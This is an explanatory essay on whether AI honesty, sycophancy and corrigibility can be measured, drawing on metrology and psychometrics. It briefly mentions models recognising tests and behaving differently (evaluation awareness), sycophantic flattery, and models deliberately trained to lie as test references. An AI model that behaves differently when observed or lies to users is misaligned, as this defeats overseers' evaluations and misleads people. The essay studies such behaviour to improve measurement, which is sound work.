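# Can model honesty or corrigibility be a well-defined measurand?

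## What must be settled before something counts as a measurand?

Developers and researchers ascribe honesty, sycophancy and corrigibility to AI language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and try to score these traits with tests. Honesty, in its most common technical sense, is agreement between what a model asserts and what it believes. It differs from accuracy, which is agreement between what a model believes or says and the facts. Sycophancy is flattering the user or agreeing with them unduly. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its legitimate overseers. Metrology, the science of measurement, and psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, both set requirements that a number must meet before it counts as a measurement of such a trait.

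If a developer reports that a new model is 84% honest, the number could refer to several things. It could be the share of the model's answers on one test that a grader marked as honest, an estimate of how often the model will answer honestly in ordinary use, or a measure of a stable disposition that would also show in situations nobody has tried. The first interpretation requires only that the arithmetic be right. The second depends on how closely the test resembles ordinary use, and the third on whether the model has such a disposition at all. Metrologists call the quantity they intend to measure the measurand, and they expect whoever publishes a number to have specified the measurand beforehand.

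### How a language model is tested

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A system prompt usually comes before the user's message. It contains standing instructions from the developer, or from a company that builds on the model, that set the model's role and limits. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software randomly draws one according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one.

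A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Testers pick a version of the model, write a system prompt or leave it empty, send each prompt, collect one or more sampled answers and grade them. A short program can grade multiple-choice answers. Free-text answers have to be read, and because a benchmark can produce many thousands of them, this is often done by an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers according to written instructions. Each of the judge's verdicts is recorded as 1 or 0, and the published score is their average.

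Sampling error, one part of the uncertainty in that average, is easy to compute. If 1,000 independent answers give a score of 84%, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. With 100,000 answers it falls to about 0.12 points. The standard error covers only random variation among questions and answers of the same kind. A new system prompt, a stricter judge or another style of question could shift the score by much more, and extra samples taken under the old conditions would not reveal that shift.

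### The metrologists' vocabulary

The standard reference for measurement terms is the *International vocabulary of metrology*, known as the VIM after its French title. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains it, and the current version is a corrected third edition from 2012. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand* defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". The second edition had defined it as the particular quantity subject to measurement. The change matters because the quantity an instrument measures may differ from the intended one. In JCGM's example, a steel rod is measured in a room at 23 °C, but the measurand is its length at 20 °C. The reading is correct for the rod at 23 °C and must be corrected to give a value of the measurand.

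Another of JCGM's examples is closer to the problem with models. A voltmeter that draws current from a battery lowers the voltage between the terminals, so measuring the voltage changes it. An engineer who knows the internal resistances of the battery and the meter can calculate what the voltage would have been without the meter. Measurement may also change the behaviour of a model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, but nobody has an equation to correct for this.

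De Bièvre argues in *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* that, because the definition of a measurand includes intention, analysts must think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication of the results. By that standard, a developer who reports that a model is "84% honest" must also state what the percentage is of and under which conditions it was measured.

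JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.11 true quantity value* defines a true value as a value consistent with the definition of the quantity. An older school of metrology, the Error Approach, assumed that there was exactly one such value and that it could never be known. The newer Uncertainty Approach recognizes that no definition is complete, so a whole set of values is consistent with it. JCGM allows the term "essentially unique" true value when the vagueness of the definition is negligible compared with the other sources of uncertainty. Willink, in *Measurement Uncertainty and Probability*, argues that without a unique ideal result, no value can serve as the parameter in the statistics, and the familiar probabilistic treatments of uncertainty become logically invalid. If Willink is right, an error bar around an honesty score presupposes a definition of honesty precise enough to leave something close to a single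 true value.

An influence quantity is, roughly, something other than the measurand that changes the result. This broad definition follows the 1993 wording in the online vocabulary of the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), *influence quantity #00664* (2022). OIML's *influence quantity #02357* (2022) gives the narrower 2007 wording, in which an influence quantity does not affect the quantity actually measured, only the relation between what the instrument shows and the result. When a micrometer measures the length of a rod, the micrometer's temperature fits the narrower wording, but the rod's temperature does not, because a warm rod is longer.

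A reworded prompt resembles the warm rod more than the warm micrometer, because it may change what the model does and not merely how the test registers it. The broad wording therefore suits model testing better, but testers must still decide whether a given prompt condition belongs in the definition of the measurand, like the 20 °C, or among the disturbances. Electropedia's *influence quantity* (2001), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, lists three places where influence quantities can originate, and a model test has candidates in each. The sampling temperature belongs to the measured system, the LLM judge to the measuring equipment, and the system prompt, arguably, to the environment. To find the size of an effect, a tester changes one influence quantity while the measured value stays the same, and takes the difference between the two readings.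 JCGM's *[VIM3] 4.22 variation due to an influence quantity* formally defines this difference. It is easy to know that the measured value of a steel rod has stayed the same, but with a model that is often the point in dispute.

Repeatability is the closeness of results when the same people repeat the same procedure with the same equipment on the same object within a short time. Reproducibility, as defined in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.25 measurement reproducibility*, is the closeness of results when the laboratory, operators and measuring systems differ. A benchmark that gives 84% on both Monday and Tuesday is repeatable, but it is reproducible only if another team, with its own judge and its own software for running the model, also gets close to 84%.

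JCGM describes calibration as a two-step process. First, the operator measures standards with known values and uncertainties to establish how the instrument's readings relate to those values. Then the operator uses that relation to convert new readings into results. Traceability, as defined in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability*, requires a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations from the result back to a reference, each of which adds to the uncertainty. A shop's scale, for example, is traceable to a set of test weights, the weights to a national standard, and the standard to the definition of the kilogram. An honesty benchmark has no such chain, because no institute keeps a reference model of certified honesty. The nearest substitute would be a model that researchers have deliberately trained to lie, which can show whether a test catches that kind of lying.

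### A table whose length varies by 2 mm

Suppose a table's ends are not quite parallel, so that it is 1,499 mm long along one edge and 1,501 mm along the other. A tape measure with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 mm (the doubt about a result, expressed as a standard deviation) gives a length near 1,500 mm. A laser instrument with a standard uncertainty of 0.01 mm gives 1,499.32 mm in one place and 1,500.87 mm in another, and both results are right. The laser's uncertainty is fifty times smaller, but it still doesn't give a single length for the table, because "the length of the table" could mean any length from 1,499 to 1,501 mm.

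Definitional uncertainty is the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the measurand. JCGM describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand, and adds that any change in the detail leads to another definitional uncertainty.

Simple arithmetic shows how it limits the result. To combine independent components of uncertainty, metrologists add their squares and take the root:

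$$u_c = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_n^2}$$

NIST's *Combined Standard Uncertainty*, guidance from the US standards agency, calls this the "root-sum-of-squares" method. The short form holds when every component is in the units of the result and none depends on another. The general law, given in NIST's *Combining uncertainty components*, multiplies each input's uncertainty by a sensitivity coefficient, the partial derivative of the result with respect to that input, and adds covariance terms for inputs that vary together.

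If every position on the table is as good as any other, the 2 mm band amounts to a standard uncertainty of 2/√12, about 0.58 mm. Now suppose that the customer refines the definition to "the length along the centre line at 20 °C", and that this leaves a vagueness of only 0.05 mm. The combined uncertainties are then:

| Definition of the measurand | With the tape (0.5 mm) | With the laser (0.01 mm) |
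|---|---|---|
| "The length of the table" (0.58 mm) | 0.76 mm | 0.58 mm |
| "The length along the centre line at 20 °C" (0.05 mm) | 0.50 mm | 0.05 mm |

Under the loose definition, the laser reduces the uncertainty by about a quarter, and no later instrument can do noticeably better. Under the tight one, it reduces the uncertainty to a tenth. Specifying the centre line is only one way to refine the definition. Someone moving the table through a door needs its greatest length, and someone buying edging for both long sides needs the sum of their lengths. The right definition depends on the purpose, which is why JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement* lists a description of the quantity commensurate with the intended use of the result among the things that measurement presupposes.

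In a related case from the metrologist Luca Mari's *Definitional Uncertainty* (2016), a supplier measures the thickness of a sheet of material and ships it to a customer, who measures it again and gets a different figure, although both micrometers are perfect. The sheet may have changed on the way, or the two parties may have measured it in different places, in which case "the thickness of the sheet" never named one quantity. Mari concludes that a measurand is defined, not given. The slides also separate two kinds of vagueness. "Eran's height is between 1.75 and 1.85 m" is vague about the value. "The height of someone in this room is 1.80 m" is exact about the value but vague about the address, meaning the thing to which the value belongs. "The model is 84% honest" is likewise exact about the value and vague about the address.

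Mari leaves open whether anyone can reliably quantify definitional uncertainty, given that it reflects missing information, and whether to include it in the root-sum-of-squares or treat it as a separate lower limit. The figures for the table include it in the root-sum-of-squares. Treating it as a separate limit would still leave the laser measurement with an uncertainty of about half a millimetre.

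Vague definitions also cause instruments that work correctly to give different results. For example, if a drilled hole is not perfectly round, its measured diameter depends on the instrument. A micrometer touches two points, a coordinate measuring machine fits a circle to many points, and a plug gauge finds the largest cylinder that will go in.

### Ratio, interval, ordinal and nominal properties

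Properties also differ in the comparisons they allow. With a ratio property, such as mass, one thing can be twice another. An interval property, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, allows meaningful comparisons of differences but not ratios, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. An ordinal property allows only a ranking. JCGM's example is Rockwell C hardness, which is related to other quantities only through empirical relations. A nominal property, such as a person's blood group, sorts things into classes without ordering them. *Nominal properties* (Nordin, 2021) reports that in the third edition of the VIM such a property "has no magnitude", and JCGM states that measurement does not apply to it.

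The forthcoming fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) still counts ordinal properties as quantities that can be measured, even though they lack meaningful differences and ratios. It covers nominal properties in a separate chapter, where the activity is called examination and the property being examined is the examinand. Examination has nearly the same supporting concepts as measurement, including reference procedures, calibration, traceability and examination uncertainty.

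The line between quantities and nominal properties was contested. One commenter on an earlier draft wanted to define a quantity as anything comparable by ratio, order or equivalence, which would have included nominal properties and made the new chapter unnecessary. JCGM's working group refused, arguing that "nominal quantity" contradicts a century-long tradition and treats "quantity" as a synonym for "property". The dispute is partly about terminology, but the terminology reflects a real difference in what one can do with the results.

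The fourth edition was still a draft in mid-2026. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee decided on 23 January to send the final draft to its member organisations for a six-month vote. In June, ISO/IEC listed the text as "Not Published", and voting among national standards bodies was due to end on 14 July. The third edition remains current until the organisations publish the fourth. If they accept the draft, JCGM will consider only editorial comments before publication and hold substantive ones for a later edition, so the split between measurement and examination is unlikely to change.

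Whether an honest/dishonest label can be a measurement depends on what the label means. If a judge sorts answers into "true report", "lie", "evasion" and "refusal", with no claim that an evasion is more or less honest than a refusal, the property is nominal, and the judge is examining the answers rather than measuring them. An examination can still have a reference procedure and a stated uncertainty, though most published labels have neither. If "dishonest" means "below some threshold of honesty", the two labels form the coarsest possible ordinal scale and measurement applies, but whoever uses them must then explain what ordering the threshold divides. At a November 2025 workshop on metrology and AI, JCGM's working group on uncertainty concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology, and that uncertainty matters in AI classification and examination tasks.

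The percentages measure how often a label appears in a set of answers. That frequency is a valid quantity, since JCGM treats counting as a form of measurement, and 84% is exactly twice 42%. But we can't conclude that the first model is twice as honest as the second, or even that it is more honest, unless the frequency rises and falls with a model's honesty.

Ratings cause a different problem. Suppose that an LLM judge grades answers from 1 to 5 for honesty. One model gets a 3 every time, and another gets as many 1s as 5s, so both average 3. If the scale is only ordinal, the testers could just as well have written the top grade as 10, since that keeps the grades in the same order. The second model would then lead by 5.5 to 3. The ranking is therefore not a fact about the models, because it depends on which numbers the testers chose for the grades.

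### What psychometrics adds

Psychologists have long had to work without anything like a reference rod, and they have terms for discussing whether a test measures what it claims to measure, which metrology mostly takes for granted. A construct is an abstract attribute, such as anxiety or honesty, that researchers infer from indicators rather than observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct. Validity is a property of that interpretation rather than of the test, so the same set of answers may be good evidence of how far a model follows its system prompt but poor evidence of how honest it is.

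Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements give the same result. In the classical theory it is the share of the variation in scores that is not error:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} - \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{observed}}}$$

Reliability differs from the metrologist's repeatability, which concerns the scatter of results for a single object, because it also depends on how much the objects differ from one another. If ten models all score between 83% and 85% and the error on each score is about one percentage point, the test has decent repeatability but almost no reliability, because most of the difference between the models' scores is noise. High reliability also doesn't guarantee validity, since a bathroom scale that always shows 3 kg too much is as reliable as a correct one.

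Two kinds of evidence bear on validity. Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct agree, so two honesty tests should rank a group of models in much the same order. Discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs do not agree too closely. An honesty score that correlates very closely with a factual knowledge score may be measuring knowledge instead, since a model that knows more will say fewer false things whether or not it is honest. A claim to have measured honesty needs both kinds of evidence, because tests that share a flaw will also agree with each other.

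Measurement invariance holds when a test relates to the construct in the same way across the groups or conditions compared. In a translated anxiety questionnaire, one phrase may come out stronger than the original, so that French and English speakers who are equally anxious get different scores. In symbols, with $X$ for the score, $\theta$ for the level of the construct and $g$ for the group, invariance requires

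$$P(X \mid \theta, g) = P(X \mid \theta)$$

so that once the level is fixed, the group makes no further difference. If larger models see through a trick question that smaller ones miss, a large and a small model of equal honesty will get different scores, and the comparison between them fails even if the test works well within each size. The formula takes for granted that there is a $\theta$, an unobserved (latent) variable behind the scores. Operationalists, who hold that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it, deny that anything of the kind is needed.

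### Five conditions

Between them the two disciplines supply a checklist for anyone who wants to call a model trait a measurand.

1. *A stated bearer of the property.* The score has to belong to something definite: a set of model weights, those weights together with a system prompt, a finished product with its filters, or a single answer. A value for one of these is not automatically a value for another.

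2. *A definition with its conditions.* The definition has to name the kind of property and the circumstances, as the 20 °C does for the rod, and it has to be detailed enough for the purpose of the result. It also settles which features of the prompt and the setting are part of the measurand and which are influence quantities.

3. *At least an ordering.* It must make sense to call one bearer more honest or more corrigible than another. Where it does not, researchers can still examine and classify, but they have no measurand, and averages and rankings need a separate justification.

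4. *A procedure that responds to the property and not to something else.* The result should change when the property changes and stay put when only other things do. Knowledge, obedience, style and the recognition of a test are all things to which a procedure for scoring honesty might respond instead.

5. *Agreement between independent procedures within stated uncertainty.* Frigerio and colleagues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* relate, distinguish consistency across environments from consistency across instruments and models of measurement, and call a set-up that achieves only the former "pre-measurement". As a working rule, two results should differ by no more than about $2\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}$. Two benchmarks that share an LLM judge are not fully independent. The uncertainty may be large: De Bièvre gives the case of ultra-low traces of dioxin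 in chicken, where a relative uncertainty of 100% can be fully appropriate for the intended use. But somebody has to state it, and it has to include the part that comes from the definition.

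## Is there a trait behind the scores, or do the scores define the trait?

The formula for measurement invariance contained θ, a model's level of honesty whether or not anybody tests it. Physicists and psychologists have argued for about a century over whether such a symbol must refer to something real. The answer determines what a developer can infer from a score. If θ exists, a good test gives evidence of how the model will behave in situations outside the test, whereas a score with no trait behind it only describes answers the model has already given.

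### One concept for each procedure

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. The known gauges failed at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones and ask what "pressure" meant where no instrument had yet worked. Einstein's theory of relativity also worried him. Einstein had shown that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the observer's motion, whereas physicists had assumed that the answer was the same for everyone. Bridgman concluded in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

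The view that the scores define the trait is operationalism. Bridgman thought that a builder who measures a wall with a rod and a surveyor who measures distance with light are, strictly speaking, measuring two different lengths, which should have different names. By the same reasoning, two honesty benchmarks with different prompts and judges measure different properties, so it isn't puzzling if a model does well on one and badly on the other.

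The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that if every new procedure creates a new concept, concepts would multiply without end and science would lose the unified account it aims for. Hasok Chang, who recounts the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), adds a point from Donald Gillies: if the procedure defines the concept, every procedure is automatically valid, and nobody can ask whether a test measures what it should. Bridgman's answer to Hempel was that two procedures might measure the same thing, but nobody may assume that they do. If both give the same numbers, within error, wherever both can be used, people may keep one name for what they measure. By this standard, anyone who says that two tests both measure "honesty" has to show that their results agree.

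Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his slogan was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Many psychologists kept using procedures to measure constructs without accepting that the procedures defined them. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, used the time since the last feeding as his indicator of hunger but didn't deny that hunger was a feeling. Choosing a procedure to stand for a construct is called operationalisation, and every benchmark author does it.

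Problems arise when the test procedure replaces the definition of the trait. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) says that developers often go straight from a short definition of a contested concept to the test items, which makes it hard to know exactly what they have measured. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that a benchmark measures a capability only as defined by the theory built into the benchmark. Developers can therefore rely on operationalism without intending to, and end up with a score that is defensible only if the test defines the trait.

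### A place in a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wanted psychologists to be able to discuss anxiety or intelligence without equating either with any single test. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from the laws it appears in. Some of these laws connect it to observations, and others connect it to other constructs. Together the laws form a "nomological network".

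Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation alone could equally mean that the test measures academic ambition. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety and not ambition, and we can see that without having to say what anxiety consists of.

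A network for honesty might include the predictions that a more honest model admits its own mistakes more often and is less swayed by a reward for a false answer. It would also specify which traits should be unrelated to honesty. Cronbach and Meehl use this kind of expectation to calculate the minimum share of a test's reliable variance that is irrelevant to the trait. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If honesty is likewise defined as independent of trivia knowledge, and an honesty score correlated 0.70 with a trivia score, at least 49% of the honesty score's reliable variance would be irrelevant to honesty.

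The account's originators admit that the construct is vague while the laws are incomplete, and that people who accept different networks can't validate a test for one another. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid will convince the first that it isn't. The same would happen with two researchers who disagree about whether a misleading omission is dishonest.

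Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends the network account for language models. Using the account doesn't commit researchers to any claim about what exists inside a model, and they can give one model hundreds of tests, which they can't do with human volunteers. His worked example is reasoning, for which psychologists have a mature theory of how it relates to working memory, processing speed and other abilities. Honesty has no theory as detailed, for people or for models, so researchers would still have to develop most of one to apply the account to honesty.

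### Reflective and formative models

Two statistical models put the choice into equations. In the reflective model, each score depends on a latent variable η:

$$x_j = \lambda_j \eta + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on test $j$, the loading $\lambda_j$ is the strength with which that test responds to the trait, and $\varepsilon_j$ is error. If η has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent of it and of each other, then for any two tests

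$$\operatorname{cov}(x_j, x_k) = \lambda_j \lambda_k$$

With standardised scores and loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation is 0.56. It can be zero only if one loading is zero, meaning that one test's score doesn't depend on the trait. Reflective indicators of a single trait must therefore correlate, and the correlation must disappear among subjects with the same η. As an exception, Cronbach and Meehl mention that a second attribute can hide the correlation by raising one score and lowering the other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same reflective model, with several latent variables, to AI benchmarks.

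When an answer is simply honest or dishonest, psychometricians replace the straight line with an item response curve. A common form is

$$P(X_{ij} = 1 \mid \theta_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the level of model $i$, $b_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$ and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates high levels from low ones. Suppose that a question tempts a model mildly to lie, with $b = 0$ and $a = 1.5$. A model at θ = −1 answers honestly 18% of the time, a model at 0 half the time and a model at 1 about 82% of the time. With a stronger temptation, $b = 2$, the third model falls to 18% as well. The curve thus separates the honesty of the model from the difficulty of the question, which a raw percentage can't do.

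In the formative model the direction is reversed, and the scores make up the construct:

$$\eta = \sum_j \gamma_j x_j + \zeta$$

The γs are weights and ζ is a remainder. The standard example is socioeconomic status, built from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status, not the other way round. The equation doesn't require income and education to correlate, and dropping either one changes what the index means.

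Suppose an honesty benchmark has three equally weighted parts: resisting pressure to lie, admitting ignorance and reporting one's own mistakes. One model scores 90, 90 and 30, and another scores 70 on each, so both average 70. This average is acceptable as an index, although somebody has to defend the choice of weights. But if the three parts are supposed to be good reflective indicators of a single trait, the first model's uneven scores are a serious anomaly.

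An average is a formative construct because it is defined by the scores it is calculated from, whatever its publisher believes. The same is true of principal components, which are often used to reduce many scores to a few. Borsboom (2006) describes them as "caused" by their indicators in much the same way as sum scores. Even using the classical reliability formula doesn't require assuming a trait, since Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, classes the "true score" behind it as an operationalist concept.

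### The case for a real attribute

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that anyone who uses the reflective model is already committed to realism about the trait. Suppose an intelligence test ranks John above Jane. Statisticians can calculate the probability that this ranking is wrong, but it can be wrong only if John and Jane have a true order that doesn't depend on the test result. Operationalists define the order as the test result, so for them the ranking cannot be wrong. They also cannot state the hypothesis that three test items, a, b and c, all measure the same thing, because they take a and b to define one concept and b and c another. Adaptive testing depends on that hypothesis, since it gives people different questions and places them on one scale.

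*Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2004) defines a test as valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. As Freiesleben summarises it, this requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. These conditions are stricter than requiring correlation. If LLM judges gave high marks to a plain, modest style, and honest models happened to write that way, the scores would correlate with honesty without measuring it.

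A good statistical fit doesn't prove that the attribute exists. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of people tossing a set of coins while a researcher records heads as correct answers. The results fit the Rasch model, a standard item response model, perfectly, even though no coin-tossing ability produced them.

Language models provide a less artificial case. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire that included reversed items, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. They modelled each response as

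$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $k_j$ is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one, and $b_i$ (here a property of the model, not of the item) is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the question. The trait moves the two kinds of item in opposite directions and the bias moves them together. The covariance between a model's average on ordinary items and its average on reversed ones is therefore the variance of $b$ minus the variance of θ, and its sign shows which is larger.

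The correlation for neuroticism was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. Across the five personality traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models answered every item with the same number. The proprietary models, which were the most capable in the group, showed less bias than the others but still more than people did.

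Meyer and colleagues also tested risk preference, using both questionnaires and behavioural tasks such as choices between lotteries. Across all 29 instruments, they could predict apparent reliability almost entirely from the share of items on which the trait and the bias lead to opposite answers. An honesty test can therefore be open to the same problem even if it scores behaviour. If the honest answer to most items is "no, that's wrong", a model with a habit of disagreeing will look consistently honest on every test built that way. Such scores do have a common cause, as the reflective model requires, but it isn't the trait named in the test's title. Realists can take some comfort, because Meyer and colleagues found the artefact by separating a trait from the scores, which a strict operationalist has no grounds for doing.

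### Degrees or kinds

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell objects to the assumption, which the realists share with most of psychology, that psychological attributes are quantities. *On the philosophical foundations of psychological measurement* (Maul, Torres Irribarra and Wilson, 2016) quotes him as insisting that in science "measurement" means only "the assessment of quantity". Whether an attribute is a quantity is then a factual question. Length is one, because two rods laid end to end have a length equal to the sum of theirs. Michell complains that psychologists proceed to the statistics without testing whether their attributes have this kind of structure.

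Borsboom and colleagues report that a factor model with one continuous latent variable and a model that sorts subjects into two types can generate exactly the same means, variances and covariances. The same is true of a model with five factors and one with six types. If we extract a single "honesty factor" from the scores of fifty AI models, we can't tell from the covariances whether the models differ in their degree of honesty or fall into two kinds.

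Additive conjoint measurement offers an indirect way to check whether honesty is a quantity, since two models' honesty can't be laid end to end like two lengths. Suppose that a model's honesty and the temptation in a prompt add together to determine how often it lies. Then a model that lies less than another under slight temptation must also lie less under strong temptation. If the order flips, the simple additive model is wrong. This check is much more practical for models than for people, because testers can vary the temptation and collect thousands of answers at each level. In people, as Maul and colleagues note, measurement error interferes with the check.

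Mari, Maul and colleagues (2016), in *Quantities, Quantification, and the Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Measurement*, reject Michell's premise and argue that quantification is neither necessary nor sufficient for measurement. The draft fourth edition of the metrologists' vocabulary also counts a property as measurable if its values can only be ordered. On that view, Michell's objection rules out calling one model "twice as honest" as another and casts doubt on averages, but it still allows "more honest" if somebody has checked that the order holds.

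### Between models and inside one

Borsboom and colleagues think that intelligence test data do not support the claim that Einstein scored well because of his intelligence. The latent variable in a standard test model accounts for differences between people measured once, so it can explain why Einstein scored higher than John. Explaining why Einstein answered a question correctly would require describing what he did. Given the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, he looks at the numbers, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. This account does not include intelligence as a separate step.

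The structure of the differences between people may not match the structure within any of them. Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated people who each had their own latent structure, some with one factor, some with two or more. When they analysed the whole group at a single point in time, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, although it was wrong for most of the individuals. Naftali Weinberger has replied that if a latent variable causes anything, it must do so within the individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits him with spelling out the strong assumptions that causal readings of these models need.

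Even if a factor neatly separates fifty AI models by honesty, it may not correspond to a single cause inside any of them. One model might score low because its training rewarded pleasing answers, and another might get the same score because it loses track of what it said earlier. A remedy for one might do nothing for the other.

The item response curve gives a model at θ = 1 an 82% chance of answering a question honestly. This could mean that each such model answers honestly 82% of the time, or that 82% of such models always do. To find out which is true of people, a psychologist would have to ask the same person the same question many times and wipe their memory in between. The test is far easier to run on models, because testers can start every run from an empty context.

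Researchers can also change an individual model. Borsboom and colleagues accept that height can act as a cause within one person, because platform shoes would make Einstein taller and let him reach a higher shelf, just as a taller man could. To test honesty in the same way, researchers could retrain one model, or alter its internal activity, so that it became more honest on some items. They could then check whether its scores on the other items rose in the same proportions as those scores differ between models. If they did, the same dimension would apply within and between models.

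### What each side can point to

A realist about honesty in models has two candidates for the attribute. The first is a mechanism, an identifiable part of the network whose state determines whether the model answers honestly. The weights as a whole don't qualify, because they cause every answer a model gives. Freiesleben considers this the realist's natural reply but finds the evidence fragmentary. So far, researchers have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and not for complex capabilities, though they could still find one for honesty.

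The other candidate is a stable disposition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for dispositionalist philosophers, having a belief or desire means having a suitable set of dispositions across a range of actual and possible circumstances. Honesty could be real in the same sense without being located anywhere in the model. This is testable because a disposition should affect behavior in more than one way. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets out a test of whether a model's different outputs fit a single underlying belief state that can be used to predict other outputs. It reports that concepts like belief can be useful for explaining and aligning model decisions, though so far only in one-off decision problems.

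*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) hypothesises that AI systems have stable latent attributes. It is right to treat this as a hypothesis, because some similar ones have already failed. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) applied tests of sexism, racism and morality to 17 models. The scores related to one another as the theory of the tests predicts, but they did not reflect what the models did in downstream tasks. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) uses the term "measurement phantoms" for regularities of language that researchers mistake for psychological traits.

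Results like these make operationalism look prudent. Its best version relies on a kind of validity, described by Cronbach and Meehl, that needs no hidden attribute. A tester specifies a universe of situations, accepts it as the definition of the variable and samples from it. "Honesty" could then mean the rate of honest answers over, say, all the medical questions that a certain product receives in a year. A score from such a sample can be wrong, because the sample can be unrepresentative by chance, and it supports predictions about questions that nobody has asked yet. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) makes a related argument that benchmarks capture behaviour under particular conditions, not intrinsic properties, and that evaluators should therefore state those conditions rather than give up measuring.

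An operationalist gives up claims about anything outside the specified universe. Bridgman accepted this limit and called any statement about untested regions a "conventionalized extrapolation". Cronbach and Meehl answered that practitioners can't work under it, because a counsellor has to forecast how someone will act in situations for which there are no data. Developers who release a model to millions of people face the same problem. If they can list in advance the situations that matter, the sampled rate is enough and they don't need θ. They usually can't do this for honesty under rare and serious temptation, so a forecast has to depend on something in the model that carries over from one situation to the next.

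### How temperature became measurable

Physicists once faced the same difficulty with temperature. They needed a good thermometer to measure it, but they couldn't tell whether a thermometer was good without already knowing the temperature. So they couldn't settle what temperature is separately from what counts as measuring it. Philosophers of measurement such as Bas van Fraassen and Eran Tal discuss this as the problem of coordination.

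Cronbach and Meehl describe how scientists came to measure temperature without relying on touch. They began with things that felt hotter or colder, and noticed that a column of mercury rose in roughly the same order. Observers agreed more about the height of the mercury than about how hot things felt. The mercury also revealed regularities that touch had missed: samples of the same substance melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with the reading. Finally, the kinetic theory explained these regularities. By then, scientists trusted the thermometer over touch when the two disagreed, though they had first accepted it because it roughly agreed with touch.

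The process can go wrong, as Chang shows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with the example of Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century potter. Wedgwood's kilns were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, and built a scale assuming that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature. When he later converted it to Fahrenheit, using the expansion of silver as a bridge, his air furnace came out at 21,877 °F. The chemist John Daniell objected that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, and that the extra fuel and draught needed to melt it could not justify the enormous gap between those two points on Wedgwood's scale. Daniell didn't need a better thermometer to show that the numbers were wrong, because he knew from practice how metal behaves in fire.

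Honesty testing is still close to the stage at which people judged temperature by touch. People can tell that some answers are lies, and they use those judgements to check their tests. They also have some practical knowledge like Daniell's, such as that a test is wrong if a model trained to lie outscores the original, whatever theory of honesty one holds. The harder step, like Wedgwood's, is to extend the measurement, in this case from answers in a short chat to the conduct of an agent that works alone for a day. Bridgman's rule was that the new procedure must agree with the old one wherever both can be used. For honesty, that means finding tasks short enough to score both ways and comparing the results before anyone uses the new scale on day-long tasks.

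## What do tests of model honesty measure?

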